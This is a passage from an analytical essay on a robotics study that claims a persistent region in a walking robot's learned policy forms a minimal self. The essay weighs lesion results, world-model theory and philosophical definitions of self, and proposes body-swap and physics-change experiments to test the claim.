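The lesion result is harder to explain this way, because damaging some of a set of near-copies should do little harm. In the first layer, a 40-unit lesion covers about half of the large region or two thirds of the task region, so if the units are redundant, the task lesion should be worse. But in the second layer, the large region has only about 30 units, so a lesion there would destroy all of it, while a task lesion would destroy only 30 of roughly 80 units. Lesioning one layer at a time would show whether the extra harm comes from the second layer.

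The lesion experiment also measures how well a damaged policy learns its next behaviour, not how much a finished policy relies on the region. Adding an intact policy and random sets of units to both experiments as controls would show whether the large region or the set of task units is special.

### From a persistent region to a self

The step from these results to a self depends on three premises:

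- The agent is the only thing that stays the same across tasks.
- The persistent region encodes what stays the same.
- Continuity through change is enough for a minimal self.

Lipson's laboratory has used the premise about the agent before. *Egocentric visual self modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation* (2026) argues that a robot's tasks and environment may change often while the robot itself stays relatively constant. A robot that models itself separately from everything else can therefore reuse that self-model for new tasks.

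In the walking study, though, the environment stayed constant too. Gravity, friction, the flat ground, the 48 observed numbers and the learning algorithm were the same in every phase. Part of the reward was also constant, since turning and hopping both penalise sideways drift and jerky commands. Each phase also started from the weights of the last one, so units that training barely altered would persist whatever they encoded. The researchers kept the simulator's default settings so that nobody could attribute the result to finely tuned environment choices. That was sensible, but it means the study can't separate the effect of the body from that of the environment.

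Theory also gives a reason to expect the two to be mixed. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, discusses Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent performing well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. For a walking robot, the next state depends as much on gravity and friction as on leg length and motor strength.

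The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, a fully observed environment and a rich family of tasks, which three behaviours hardly provide, so it doesn't prove anything about this robot. But it does suggest that the knowledge useful for every task is knowledge of how the body and the world behave together.

### What the region might encode

Persistence can't show what a region encodes. Training a linear probe on the region's activations is poorly suited to finding out whether it encodes the body's properties, because leg length and weight are the same in every reference state, so no activation can vary with them. A probe could read torso height or joint speed, but these describe what the body is doing and vary with the behaviour.

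The body could still have shaped the region's weights. For example, a unit might respond to a combination of joint angles that makes this robot tip over, and that response would be useful in all three behaviours. To show that the response depends on the body, a researcher would need to compare policies trained with different bodies.

The large region is clearest in the first hidden layer, where each unit depends on a single weighted sum of the current observations. Such a unit can detect a posture or a movement, but it can give at most a crude forecast of what the body will do next.

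The laboratory's earlier robots had more explicit self-models. A Columbia Engineering announcement describes a robot that started with no information about whether its body was a spider, a snake or an arm. After a period of random movement and about a day of computing, it had built a simulation of itself, which it used to handle new tasks and detect damage. Researchers can check such a self-model by comparing its predictions with the real body. They can't check a persistent region this way because it makes no explicit predictions.

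### Whether continuity is enough

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues draw their definition of a minimal self from several philosophers. John Locke described a person as the same thinking thing in different times and places. Paul Ricoeur held that identity involves more than strict sameness and that selfhood persists through change. Derek Parfit argued that what matters may be continuity between mental states rather than a hidden self. Maurice Merleau-Ponty grounded the basic sense of self in the body and its actions. From these accounts, the researchers conclude that the best candidate for a robot's self is the part of the controller that stays relatively stable while helping the same body act.

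They anticipate the objection that they have only found a generic shared backbone, a set of units useful for many tasks. They reply that a backbone would satisfy the requirement of continuity, but not Merleau-Ponty's requirement that the self organise the body's actions. This reply isn't convincing on its own, because any backbone that a robot's controller uses will help its body act. The evidence that the region does more than the task units to organise the body's actions comes from the two small intervention effects.

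The definition also covers things that nobody would call a self. For example, a controller might begin with a fixed step that rescales each sensor reading. That step would stay the same through every task, and the robot could not move properly without it, so it would meet both requirements.

Locke and Ricoeur both asked for more than persistence. In the passage the researchers quote, Locke also required a person to be able to consider itself as itself. Ricoeur distinguished selfhood from sameness, and a persistence score measures only how much has stayed the same.

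Research on people suggests that a sense of self has several components. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society's website, describes how people can lose the feeling that they own or control a part of their body, as in alien hand syndrome, or can feel that they control a part that doesn't exist. It discusses three researchers' proposal to study these components by building them into robots one at a time. On that view, a stable region in a policy would supply at most one component. A sense of control would need something else, such as a way to tell the robot's own movements from those caused by a push.

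Jhunjhunwala and colleagues claim only that the region meets a minimal definition of a self, continuity through change in the same physical agent. They state that they have no evidence of human-like consciousness or self-reflective awareness. Lipson was similarly cautious in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), which announced that an earlier robot from the laboratory had learned a model of its entire body. He called self-modelling a primitive form of self-awareness, trivial compared with that of humans.

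Readers who accept the definition can therefore accept the word "self" without believing anything about the robot's experience. Whether the region relates specifically to the body is still an open empirical question.

### Changing the body instead of the task

The most direct test is to change the body and keep the tasks. The laboratory has already done this with explicit self-models. GlobalSpec reports that in the study of the robot that simulated itself, the researchers replaced a piece of its arm with a part of a different shape. The robot detected the change, updated its self-model and went on picking up and placing objects. Columbia Engineering describes a more recent study in which robots learned to model their own shape from video from a single ordinary camera, and Lipson says such a model can adjust to wear and damage. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also suggest studying agents whose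 bodies people repair, extend or reconfigure.

For the walking robot, a researcher could take a policy from late in a continual run and make three copies. One would move on to its next behaviour as usual. The others would keep their current behaviour, one with a different body and one with different physics. Each explanation of the region predicts a different pattern:

| What changes | The region reflects the body | The region reflects body and world together | The score reflects redundancy |
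|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The length of one leg | Large change | Large change | Little change |
| Gravity or friction | Little change | Large change | Little change |

The existing study covers only the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result.

In such an experiment, the new body would need the same sensors and motors so that the network still fits. Shortening one leg is better than adding weight, because a heavier robot behaves in some ways like one in stronger gravity. The changes to the body and the world should be equally disruptive, for instance by cutting the reward by the same amount before retraining. A fourth copy that continued training without either change would show how much the region changes by itself. The reference set should include states from every version of the robot and its world, with a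 separate score for each, because a posture common with four equal legs may never occur with a short one.

A related experiment would vary the physics throughout training while keeping the body the same. If the persistent region mostly reflects gravity and friction, it should shrink or disappear. Another experiment, suggested by the example of the two swimmers, would teach a fourth behaviour to policies that had learned three and to policies that had only walked, after equal amounts of training. If the theory is right, the policies that had learned three behaviours will learn the new one faster, and freezing their persistent region won't remove the advantage.

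Other researchers could run many of these tests, since the paper links to a public repository with the training code, the analysis tools and some of the checkpoints. No one seems to have published a response to the study yet.

The body swap would also separate two meanings of "self" that the original experiment doesn't distinguish. If the region reorganises when a leg is shortened, that supports the claim that it encodes the body, but then it isn't what persists when the body changes. If the region stays the same, it persists through the change, as a person remains the same person after losing a leg, but it probably doesn't encode the leg.
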